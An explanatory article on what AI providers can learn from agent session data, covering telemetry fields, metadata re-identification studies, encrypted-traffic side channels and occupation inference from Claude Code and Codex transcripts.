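# What AI providers can infer from aggregate usage data across millions of agent sessions

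## What a provider records when an agent runs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task, such as running code, reading files or sending messages. Many agents depend on a language model that runs on the servers of the company offering it, called the provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Each time the agent needs the model to decide the next step, it sends the provider a request. The provider can record what the request contained, which account sent it, when, and what followed. A session is one continuous piece of work between an agent and a user or program, and a provider with a popular product receives requests from millions of sessions.

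From the records of millions of agent sessions, a provider can draw conclusions that it couldn't draw from any single record. It may be able to estimate what job a user does, what product a company is building, or which kinds of work are moving to AI across an economy. What it can infer depends first on what data reaches its servers.

### One session, step by step

The following session is invented, but the kinds of records in it appear in the documentation of real coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Dana is a developer at a small company that sells appointment software to dental clinics. On a Thursday evening, she opens a coding agent in the company's code folder and asks it to find out why reminder emails have gone out an hour late since the clocks changed, and to fix the problem.

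The agent program runs on Dana's laptop, but the model runs remotely. The program sends her request and background material to the provider, and the model answers with text or with a tool call, a single action such as reading a file. The program carries out the action on the laptop and sends the result in a new request. This loop repeats until the task ends. The provider therefore receives everything the model has to read to choose the next step. When the software company Speedscale captured Claude Code's network traffic, it saw directory listings and file contents sent as tool results.

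The table separates three kinds of data. Content is the text, files and code that pass through the session. Metadata is other data about the session, such as the account, time, length, tool names and token counts (tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure and bill for text). The third kind, in the last column, is data the provider produces itself. In the final step, the agent makes a commit, which saves the change to the project's history, and opens a pull request, which proposes the change to Dana's colleagues.

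| Step | Content | Metadata | What the provider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana types her request | The request; the project's instruction file, which names two clinic chains among the customers | Account, organisation, time, model, program version | An entry for a new session |
| The agent lists the folder and reads three files | File names and source code | Tool names, success, duration, token counts | A charge for each request |
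| The agent opens the bug report in the company's issue tracker | The report, including a clinic's complaint | Name of the connected service, outcome of the call | A classifier's verdict on possible misuse (here, no flag) |
| The agent runs the tests, which fail | The command and the error message | Tool name, failure, duration | Further charges |
| The agent proposes an edit; Dana rejects it, explains why, and accepts a second one | Old and new code; Dana's correction | One rejection, one acceptance, lines added and removed | Dana's totals for the day |
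| The tests pass; the agent makes a commit and a pull request | Test output, description of the change | One commit, one pull request | A match with the company's GitHub records, if the company has connected them; in research samples, labels for the type of work and its success |

An entry in the table means that the provider receives the data or can generate it, not that an employee looks at it.

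The content column also grows faster than the number of rows. Anthropic's interface for developers is stateless by default, meaning it keeps no conversation between requests, so the program sends the full history each time. While the agent is using tools, Anthropic requires that history to include earlier tool calls. Dana's last request may therefore repeat the complaint, the source code and her correction.

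The line between content and metadata is fairly clear at the extremes. OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that use Codex, lists the text of prompts and responses among the logs a customer can export, and describes metadata as information such as who ran a task, when, with which model and on how much material. Labels from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, are harder to place. OpenAI counts classifier outputs as metadata "derived from" customer content in the logs it keeps to detect abuse. If a classifier labeled Dana's session as health-related, the label would be as short as a timestamp but would still reveal information found only in the content.

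OpenAI also has a category of "system data", which covers account information, usage statistics and billing but excludes customer content. It includes the structured output schema, the template a customer supplies for the model's answers. Field names in the template, such as "patient_age" and "missed_appointments", can reveal a lot about the customer's software.

### Two streams of telemetry

Telemetry is data that a program automatically reports about its own operation. Coding agents can produce two separate streams of it, one for the customer and one for the provider. The customer's stream has far more detailed documentation.

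The customer's stream usually follows OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* describes three kinds of data for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Traces connect the steps of a session, metrics are numbers such as token counts, and events record single actions such as a rejected edit. An administrator at Dana's company would turn on the export and choose where to send the data.

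Anthropic's field list for Claude Code, as of November 2026, shows how detailed these records can be. They include identifiers for the session and the organisation, and the length of each prompt. For each tool call, the program records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, its duration in milliseconds, the category of any error, and the size in bytes of the input and output. For each request to the model, it records token counts and an estimated cost. Another identifier links every request and tool call to the prompt that triggered it, so the employer could reconstruct the order of events in Dana's evening without reading anything she typed. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the logging of prompts, responses and tool details as off by default, though an administrator can turn it on. Copilot's export has the same default.

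The provider receives less detail than a customer can export. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends Anthropic operational metrics on latency, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths, and sends error reports to Sentry, an outside error-logging service. Users can switch both off. Anthropic's telemetry never includes the identity of the code repository, which a customer can add to its own export.

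OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* fully lists the metrics Codex collects. By default, Codex reports many metrics, including the number of tool calls in a turn, the tokens used, how long the turn took, whether the user approved or denied an action, and whether the working folder is under version control. It reports that the agent used the shell (the tool that runs commands), but not the command itself. OpenAI describes these metrics as anonymous and free of personally identifiable information.

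Those omissions give limited protection, because the provider receives the prompt, the code and the command separately from telemetry, in the requests the model needs to do its work. If Dana uses Codex, the metrics show OpenAI that some shell call failed, while the next request contains the command and its full error message. A setting that removes prompts from telemetry keeps them out of the employer's monitoring system but does not change what the model's host receives.

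The host can vary. A company may run Claude Code on models served by Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, in which case Anthropic's metrics and error reports are normally off by default. Unless the customer disables the check, the agent still sends Anthropic a site's hostname, but not the full address, for comparison with a blocklist before it fetches a web page. A user can also choose to send Anthropic the whole conversation, including code, by running the feedback command.

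### Why a session discloses more than a chat

Chat users choose what to type or paste, but an agent gathers what it needs itself once the user has made a request. Dana typed only two messages, yet the provider received the names of two customers, a complaint from one of them, three source code files and the layout of a folder, none of which she had picked out.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. Most of the material in such a session therefore comes from the agent's work rather than the person's messages.

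Several kinds of that material rarely appear in a chat. One is the project instructions that teams write for the agent. Codex, for example, looks for these in a file called AGENTS.md and includes part of it in the first turn of a session. File names and folder structure show how a product is put together. Commands and error messages show which systems a company runs and where they fail. Connected services bring in text that other people wrote, such as the clinic's complaint.

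Perhaps the largest difference between chats and agent sessions is how much they record about the outcome. A person who asks a chatbot for advice often leaves without saying whether it worked. An agent session contains test results, retries and commits, which Anthropic's researchers used to judge success. They required at least one hard signal, such as a passing test suite or a commit that matched the work, to count a session as a verified success. They also compared a model's reading of the transcripts with automatic telemetry, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that their classifier labelled as creating or modifying code.

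A provider can also record what happens after a session ends. For companies that connect their GitHub accounts, Anthropic correlates Claude Code sessions with commits and pull requests, and its dashboard for administrators counts the pull requests and lines of code that shipped with the agent's help. However, the June study could not measure whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

### First-party products and API traffic

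Dana's agent is a first-party product, meaning the provider makes both the application and the model. The application can detect when a session begins and ends and label its records by session. When a customer turns on tracing, Claude Code also puts a trace identifier into each request it sends directly to Anthropic. The identifier links events on the laptop to the processing on Anthropic's servers.

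Application programming interface (API) traffic consists of requests that customers' own software sends to the model. Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers patients' questions for clinics. The requests come from the company's server under the company's credentials. One account may carry requests from thousands of patients, and the company's software decides when one conversation ends and another starts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that Anthropic can follow Claude Code work from start to finish but has "no reliable way" to group separate API requests into sessions.

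Each request normally includes the earlier conversation, so a single late request can show much of a session. But the provider may struggle to tell whether two requests belong to the same session. It could try to match requests by their shared text, but this would fail when agents condense long histories to save space or hand parts of a task to subagents that make their own requests. It would also fail when customers write the model's earlier messages themselves, since the history may then describe an exchange that never took place.

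How much of an agent's session a provider can reconstruct from API traffic depends as much on which API functions the customer's software calls as on whether the customer built that software. Some of OpenAI's functions store conversations or an agent's state on its servers until the customer deletes them. OpenAI already has the whole record for customers who use these functions, so using the API does not by itself keep a session's requests separate.

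### Three meanings of "aggregate"

Descriptions of usage data lean heavily on the word "aggregate", which can mean three things with very different consequences for Dana.

Aggregate data can mean pooled records, which are many raw records kept together. The provider would store Dana's session with millions of others, still complete and still under her account, and could then compare it with them.

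Aggregate data can mean computed statistics, such as sums, averages and counts, which may still describe one identifiable person. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API*, a service for administrators, offers "daily aggregated" metrics in which each row covers one user's activity on one day, usually with an email address. The sample row in the documentation shows a developer with 5 sessions, 1,543 lines of code added, 12 commits, 45 edits accepted and 5 rejected, and an estimated cost of $10.25. OpenAI's analytics for Codex also return a row per user unless the administrator asks for totals across the workspace.

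Or it can mean the statistics that a provider releases to outsiders, such as the June study's finding that sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. Providers may add safeguards at this stage, for example by leaving out any group that contains too few customers. These safeguards do not change the pooled records behind the published figures, and a provider can promise to publish only aggregates while still keeping detailed records internally.

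### People, organisations and markets

Inferences from usage data have three kinds of target, and the most familiar is a person. Attribute inference means deducing a fact that someone did not state. The June study did this for occupation, using a classifier that assigned users to occupational groups based on clues such as file names, project context and vocabulary. It assigned a group in about 70% of sessions. Dana never mentioned her job or industry, but both are clear from her session.

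A provider can also infer facts about an organisation that are spread over many people's work. If ten of Dana's colleagues began sessions on appointment software for veterinary practices, the provider could infer a new product line even if none of the ten mentioned one. Simple counts are informative too. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*, an announcement from August 2026, describes reports that show each organisation how many sessions it ran with each outside agent, such as Claude or Codex. To produce these figures for its customers' administrators, GitHub has to compute which rival tools each customer is adopting.

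The third target is a large group, such as a market, an occupation or a country. A population-level inference is a conclusion about a group that does not depend on any one member's data. The June study estimated that the value of the average Claude Code session, measured against prices for freelance work, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Removing Dana's name from her session would not hide her employer's plans, which are visible in the code. Deleting all of the employer's sessions would barely change the 27% estimate.

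## What metadata reveals without any content

If a provider deleted every prompt, file and command from Dana's session, it would still have metadata such as times, tool names and token counts. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied what could be inferred from similar records, using telephone calls, Facebook pages, location traces and card payments. They found that records without content can reveal a person's health, politics or relationships, and that a few entries are often enough to single out one person among a million. More recent work on AI services uses even less information, only the size and timing of encrypted messages.

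### Telephone records and Likes

In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting telephone metadata in bulk. To measure how sensitive such records are, Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell had volunteers install MetaPhone, an Android app that sent them call and text logs. The logs included the other party's number, the time and the length, but no audio or text. *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (Web Policy, 2014) reports that the researchers inferred medical conditions and gun ownership from the logs alone, although they had expected little from an early sample of 546 people with a few months of records each.

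*The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) describes the full study, published in 2016, which covered 823 adults, 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts over eight months. The researchers first matched 32% of 30,000 randomly chosen numbers to names using free lookups on Facebook, Yelp and Google Places. A $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches raised the share to 82%. After that, a list of calls was often enough to infer personal details. One participant had received a long call from a cardiology group and several short ones from a drugstore, and had called the hotline for a heart-rhythm monitor. The researchers inferred that the participant had a cardiac arrhythmia and later confirmed it.

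Researchers inferred from telephone metadata that one participant had bought a rifle, and later confirmed it. The inference came from frequent calls to a firearms dealer and to a manufacturer's support line, according to Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The researchers used call volume to identify a participant's romantic partner with 80% accuracy. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* reports that they also worked out the current city of 57% of participants from the businesses those people called.

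Much of this worked because a phone number often belongs to a business with one speciality. The names of connected services in an agent's metadata give similar clues. Almost every developer's agent reads files and runs commands, so those tool names reveal little about Dana. But a call to a connector for dental records software would point to her industry, without the provider needing a directory. Connectors could also link people, because accounts that use the same private connector probably belong to the same company or project.

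Some inferences don't depend on such an obvious clue. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers and the Facebook pages they had "Liked", an average of 170 each. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed it to 100 summary columns. From these, they trained simple statistical models to predict traits they already knew from profiles, questionnaires and tests.

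The models distinguished African American from Caucasian users in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and gay from straight men in 88%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had Liked an explicitly gay page. The models relied on popular pages that each carried a weak signal. Some of the links had no obvious explanation, such as Liking "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Even one random Like gave some predictive power, and each additional Like added less than the one before.

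Those percentages measure how often the model ranks a pair correctly when given one person from each group, which is much easier than classifying a person picked at random. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. A cut-off that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the other men would be consistent with the 88% figure, yet only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay. Such a model is useful for sorting a large population, for instance to target advertising, but a poor basis for a conclusion about one person.

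The method also needs training data from people whose traits are already known. Providers can produce these labels, as Anthropic did for the occupations of Claude Code users. A provider could then train a second model to predict those occupations from tool names, hours and token counts, and apply it to sessions whose content it had deleted, though no provider is reported to have done this.

### Location traces and card payments

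Other researchers have studied how many facts it takes to pick one person out of a dataset that contains no names. They choose some points at random from a person's record, such as four places with times, and check whether anyone else in the dataset matches all of them. The dataset's uniqueness, also called unicity, is the share of people who are the only match for their points.

de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, applied the measure to fifteen months of mobile phone locations for 1.5 million people. The data gave each position by the hour and only to the nearest antenna, yet four points were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped surprisingly little, because uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution. By that formula, data ten times as coarse would still keep about four-fifths of its uniqueness.

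Card payments gave a similar result. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) examined three months of transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, with each purchase dated only to the day. In its example, a man called Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one record contains both visits, it is Scott's, and it reveals all his other purchases. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the cardholders, and knowing the approximate price of each purchase raised uniqueness by 22% on average.

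The same researchers then blurred the data heavily, grouping shops in clusters of 350 and dates in windows of 15 days. Four points, with approximate prices, singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten points singled out more than 80%. Blurring therefore raises the number of facts an outsider needs to identify someone, which hinders an outsider who knows only three or four but not one who has a long record to compare.

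Location traces become less unique as the population grows, but only slowly. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extrapolated from datasets of up to a million people and estimated that, in a population of 20 million, four points would be enough to single out at least 73% of people, and five points at least 90%. The estimate assumes that people move independently, which is only roughly true of families and colleagues.

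None of these studies used AI sessions. The closest parallel to an agent user's set of tools may be the apps on a phone. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, a study of 3.5 million people in 33 countries, recorded which apps each person used in each month of a year and treated the list as a fingerprint. The fingerprints changed steadily as people tried new apps and dropped old ones. An account's mix of tools would probably change too, perhaps faster because AI agents are changing so quickly, so it should be more useful for matching records from the same month than records a year apart.

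### Uniqueness measured in bits

Information theory measures such clues in bits, which can be added together. A fact that is true of a share *p* of accounts carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. For example, a fact shared by one in eight accounts carries three bits. Singling out one of 10 million accounts takes log₂(10,000,000), or about 23 bits.

In this example, a provider has 10 million accounts on a coding agent and has removed the account identifier from a record of Dana's usage. The shares in this table are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any other shares.

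| Attribute | Share of all accounts | Bits on its own | Share of the accounts that match every row above | Bits it adds | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone | 1 in 16 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 4 | 625,000 |
| Working hours | 1 in 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 | 156,250 |
| Model choice | 1 in 8 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 3 | about 19,500 |
| Tool mix | 1 in 8,192 | 13 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | about 19 |
| Total | | 24 | | 19 | |

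If the four attributes were independent, their bits would add up to 24, slightly more than the 23 needed. Even then, an average of 0.6 other accounts would share all four attributes by coincidence, so the chance of a unique match would be only about 55%. Raising that chance to 95% would take between 27 and 28 bits.

Real attributes overlap, though. Servers often log activity in universal time, and most people work during the day, so an account's active hours already indicate its time zone. Once the time zone is known, the hours add two bits instead of four. Likewise, people who choose the same model may do similar work with similar tools, which reduces the tool mix's contribution from 13 bits to 10. In general, two facts together provide the bits of the first plus the bits of the second, measured among the accounts that share the first. In this example, the overlap removes five bits, so 19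 accounts remain instead of one.

Reducing the list of nineteen to one would take a little over four more bits. A single known event could supply them, such as a session that began within a particular hour on a particular Thursday. The location and card studies depend on this kind of detail. A time combined with a place or a shop is rare enough that a few such combinations are enough to single out one person.

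Every row in a provider's ordinary logs carries the account identifier, so the provider doesn't need distinctive usage patterns to link sessions to an account. Those patterns matter when records have lost the identifier, as in a research sample, or when one person has two accounts. If Dana used one account at work and another at home, similar hours, tools and program settings could suggest that both were hers.

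### Encrypted traffic to chatbots

Since 2024, several teams have tested how much an outsider can learn from traffic to AI services without reading it. The outsider might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café network. Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Many chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so an outsider can work out the length of each token from the packet sizes.

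*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes how Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from sequences of token lengths. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token.

McDonald and Bar Or, two researchers at Microsoft, then showed that an attacker doesn't need the lengths of individual tokens. They sent each of 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeated many times and mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers to detect the money-laundering questions from the size and timing of packets. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the targets with few false alarms. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with best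 scores between 71% and 84%, possibly because they send tokens in larger batches.

For 17 models, the researchers also projected that an attacker could find 5–20% of the conversations on the target topic without a single false alarm if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. This is their weakest result, because a test with fewer than 12,000 background questions can't precisely measure a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading it cautiously. The experiment also covered only one topic and single questions. The researchers suggest that longer conversations might leak more, but the mixed traffic of a real network might blur the signal.

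After the disclosure, OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches and inserting dummy packets also reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

A provider must decrypt each request to answer it, so it has no use for such attacks until the text is gone and only the metadata remains. The metrics that providers document for their coding agents don't include packet sizes, so the *Whisper Leak* result has little bearing on those logs. They do include token counts. According to research that McDonald and Bar Or summarise, the total number of tokens in an answer can indicate the language a model translated into, or the category it chose in a classification task. An outsider has to estimate that total from the response time, but the provider records the exact number for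 billing.

### Encrypted traffic from agents

Agents leave a more distinctive traffic pattern than chatbots because they work in steps. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary. Image generation produces a short description, a wait and then a large transfer. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) describes a classifier trained on such patterns that recognised five types of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 specialised agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy. When the traffic included agents that the classifier had never seen, its median score for identifying an agent fell somewhat but stayed above 0.80 out of 1.

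The team then tried to infer each user's occupation from the agents, reasoning that doctors and programmers rely on different ones. They sorted occupations into 12 categories and counted a success if the right one was among the top three guesses. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time if the categories were equally common. The success rate was 73.9% for 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and 58.9% when all 923 occupations were included. It was 69.1% for 49 real people whose agent preferences the team collected, though with so few people that figure could easily be several points off.

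Accuracy in this experiment rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's success at recognising agents. A provider that runs the agents on its own platform already knows which ones each account used, so it doesn't have to guess from bursts of traffic. The same method should work at least as well for a provider as for an eavesdropper if users choose among many specialised agents. It would reveal little about someone who, like Dana, does everything with one general agent, and the provider would have to rely on the tools used within the sessions instead.

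The sites that a web research agent visits may be enough to reveal what its user asked. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that run on the user's own machine, which people often choose for privacy. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains per query. A language model guessed the user's prompt from the domains and the timing of the visits, without any page content or search terms. By the team's own measure of similarity, the guesses recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the original prompts. Over several sessions, the attack inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, though the users were synthetic personas, whose questions may reveal their traits more clearly than real people's questions do.

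This result bears on Claude Code's blocklist check, which normally sends Anthropic the hostname of each site the agent is about to visit, even if another company hosts the model. Jeong and colleagues used the same kind of data, hostnames in order with times. A coding agent usually visits far fewer sites than a research agent, and nothing in Anthropic's documentation suggests that the company analyses the lookups this way. Still, a customer who moved the model to another host to keep its work private should assume that Anthropic receives the list of sites.

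In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. From traffic alone, a classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six types of prompt it was given with 76.7% accuracy. It also identified which of ten types of task a group of agents was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. Tasks were still detectable from a single agent's traffic.

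These figures come from a laboratory setting in which the attacker knew every possible answer in advance, could tell where each exchange began and ended, and had trained on labelled examples. The 60,000 exchanges came from only 60 prompts, each repeated 100 times per model. A provider of first-party products has some of these advantages. It knows which model answered and where a session starts, and it can label as many examples as it likes from sessions it is allowed to read. The provider still has to infer the task, and the experiment suggests that the rhythm of an agent's requests carries much of that information.

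Behaviour alone can be too little to identify an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a security program on a Windows computer could spot unapproved agents inside companies by what they did, for example by looking for a program that keeps a connection open and runs commands. Two such rules flagged every "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that does the same things but connects to a service with no AI in it. The paper's own detector avoided those false alarms by also checking the identity of the remote service. The test covered only 24 programs on one workstation, but it fits with the telephone study in suggesting that patterns become much more informative when they come with names, whether of a cardiology clinic, an AI service or a connector.

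### When metadata is harmless, and when unique means identified

Defenders of bulk data collection have long argued that metadata is less invasive than content. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* calls this the "appeal to metadata" and considers it at least partly flawed, because machine learning can recover sensitive facts from patterns and because people use the word "metadata" very broadly. After the Snowden leaks, Senator Dianne Feinstein stressed that the NSA's bulk records contained "no names". The Stanford team looked up 5,000 phone numbers from their volunteers' logs in three public directories and reported in Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) that linking numbers to names was "trivial".

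The argument holds for some metadata. A count of tool calls, averaged over a month, reveals almost nothing about Dana. Metadata becomes sensitive as it gains more precise times, the names of outside services and a stable identifier that links the entries. Removing the identifier reduces that sensitivity most, because nobody can then assemble a long record of one person. A provider's session logs usually have all three, and the daily totals in an employer's dashboard have at least the identifier.

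A unique record is not an identified person, though critics of data collection sometimes treat it as one. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a review, states that location data can be used to "de-identify users with an accuracy of 95%". The study it cites showed that four points match only one trace for 95% of people, which does not reveal whose trace it is. *Unique in the shopping mall* adds to the confusion by calling every unique match "reidentified". To find Scott in the card data, someone must already know that Scott visited that bakery and that restaurant on those days. The public health review also describes a test closer to real identification, which found a much smaller but still serious risk: someone who knew users' home and work addresses could pick out up to 35% of them from the two antennas they used most.

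Finding this outside knowledge is the hard part for an outsider with a leaked file. A provider often already has it, because the account includes an email address, a payment card and a company name. Even if Dana's record matched 19 others in every respect, the provider would still know it was hers. Blurred times and large groups of matching records therefore protect users from people who have the data without the account table, including the provider's own staff if the company keeps that table from them.

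For API traffic, by contrast, the billing details name only the customer whose software sends the requests. A patient who regularly asked the clinics' assistant questions at two in the morning might leave a unique pattern, but the provider would have no name to attach to it. To link the pattern to a person, the provider would need the customer's records or something the patient typed.

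## What agent sessions reveal about the people who run them

A provider that can read the content of a session can infer far more about the person than it could from times and tool names alone. It can use a language model to estimate the person's job, skill level or age from the transcript. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on their users' occupations. Academic researchers have tested whether age, gender, country and personality can be inferred from chat histories donated by volunteers.

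### Inference, disclosure and re-identification

If Dana tells the agent that she is a developer, she has disclosed her job. If the provider instead works it out from her files, that is attribute inference. Re-identification means discovering that a record with no name on it is Dana's, for instance because its times match a known event or its writing style matches her emails.

Each of these needs a different safeguard. Deleting sentences such as "I am a developer" deals with disclosure, and deleting names and account numbers makes re-identification harder. Neither prevents attribute inference, which can succeed even if nobody identifies the record's owner. A provider that already has Dana's name would learn new things about her mainly through inference.

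Agents make it harder to distinguish inference from disclosure. The complaint in Dana's session is a plain statement, but the clinic made it to her employer, and the agent sent it to the provider. Inferences can also be wrong, which disclosures usually aren't, and a provider that acts on a wrong inference treats Dana according to something false about her.

Researchers had predicted authors' traits from text for years before chatbots existed, usually by training a separate model for each trait. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) began the current line of work by giving the task to general-purpose language models. Most earlier research on privacy and language models had dealt with memorisation, the risk that a model repeats personal data from its training text. The ETH Zurich team instead tested what a model could deduce from new text, using a set of real Reddit profiles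 it had assembled. GPT-4 inferred location, income and gender with high accuracy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location, or gender from chats*.

### Occupation and expertise in Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code used a classifier to sort users into the 23 major groups of the US government's Standard Occupational Classification. The classifier could draw on file names, project context, vocabulary, and documents such as legal filings, clinical data or a curriculum. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts as a legal worker.

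The classifier labelled 70% of sessions and left the rest unlabelled because it found no clue in them. The 70% figure doesn't measure how often the labels were right. Computing was the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media. Management, sales and legal work grew fastest among the groups outside software.

Dana's session shows how the classifier could get someone's occupation wrong. Her instruction file names two clinic chains, and the agent read a complaint about reminders to patients. The classifier puts people in the computing group only when there is a clear signal that software is their job. With so many references to dentistry in the session, it might classify Dana as a clinic employee who writes code on the side.

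Claude also rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating applies to the task rather than the person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Dana rejected an edit and explained what was wrong with it, which would probably raise her rating.

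Novice and expert sessions unfolded very differently. A typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert ones. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, while those rated intermediate or higher did so 28–33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Verified success varied less by occupation, at about 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and about 26% for people in other jobs.

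The difference in the number of actions suggests that the expertise rating captures something real, because a program can count actions without judging the user. The difference in success is weaker evidence. Models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly could have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but that does not remove this problem.

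Anthropic's best-documented check compared its labels for the kind of work with telemetry, but did not test its occupation labels. Telemetry can show that a session changed code, but not whether the user is a lawyer. Anthropic reports that its classifiers in general tracked telemetry in the expected directions and agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions. However, both models could make the same mistake, and they could still disagree on many sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers are hard to validate at scale and that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

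Human labels for occupation are unreliable even when coders have a description of the job. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites studies in which expert coders agreed 42% to 71% of the time, and notes that one coder may give the same job different codes on different occasions. Detailed job codes leave more room for disagreement than 23 broad groups do, but Anthropic's classifier had only traces of the job to work from.

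### Personas in Codex

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) gave each Codex request a "persona" label, then gave each user their most frequent label over 30 days. The three broad personas are developer, general knowledge worker and personal user. These are divided into 38 finer labels, including legal and policy work, healthcare, personal finance, health and fitness, and relationships. OpenAI could check its labels against real job titles.

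For a small sample of OpenAI employees, the researchers compared the personas with the job titles in personnel records. The classifier put over 90% of engineers in the developer group and over 90% of sales staff in the knowledge worker group. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because engineers and sales staff do very different work. It also covered only the broad groups, so it gives little evidence of how often a label such as "healthcare" is right.

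For some business customers, OpenAI has good records of workers' job titles and does not have to infer their jobs. Part of the study used these customers, and the records covered 84.2% of workers at the median firm. A classifier sorted the titles by department, seniority and likely management role without reading any session. In other research, Anthropic has linked survey answers to accounts, and such answers could also be used to check inferred occupations.

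### What edited chat histories still reveal

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether deleting personal statements from chat logs protects the people who wrote them. They used complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, whose age bracket, gender and country they knew.

They first used Llama 3.3 to count what people disclosed outright. It found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, most often about work and education, habits, or state of mind. Direct statements of age or gender were rare, at 1.5% and 0.3% of the flagged messages. They then deleted every message in which the model found a direct statement about the writer's own demographics, such as age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked it to guess who had written the rest.

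The table compares the weighted F1 scores of the language model and two simpler methods. F1 combines the share of guesses for a group that were right with the share of the group's members that the method found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
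| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

When the model settled on the right gender or country, it typically did so within the first 5% of a person's history. Settling on the right age typically took 70% of the history, and the language model was barely better than the conventional model at predicting age.

The country score is the highest but probably the least surprising, since most Brazilians, for example, write in Portuguese. The researchers also used software to tag place names, but they describe using it to count disclosures rather than delete messages, so the remaining text may still have mentioned cities. Providers seldom need to infer a user's country from messages anyway, because a billing address or IP address usually indicates it.

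The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, often because it treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male. It placed many Pakistani and Nigerian users in the United States or Britain because of their fluent English or technical skill. It failed to identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. The model would probably misidentify Dana, a woman who works on software.

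Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube records for 212 of the Indian volunteers. ChatGPT was the best source for age, education and voting preference, although the score for voting was only 0.52. Search histories were better for gender, religion and income. Llama 3.3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a provider's own model might do better on all of these traits, unless its safety training led it to refuse.

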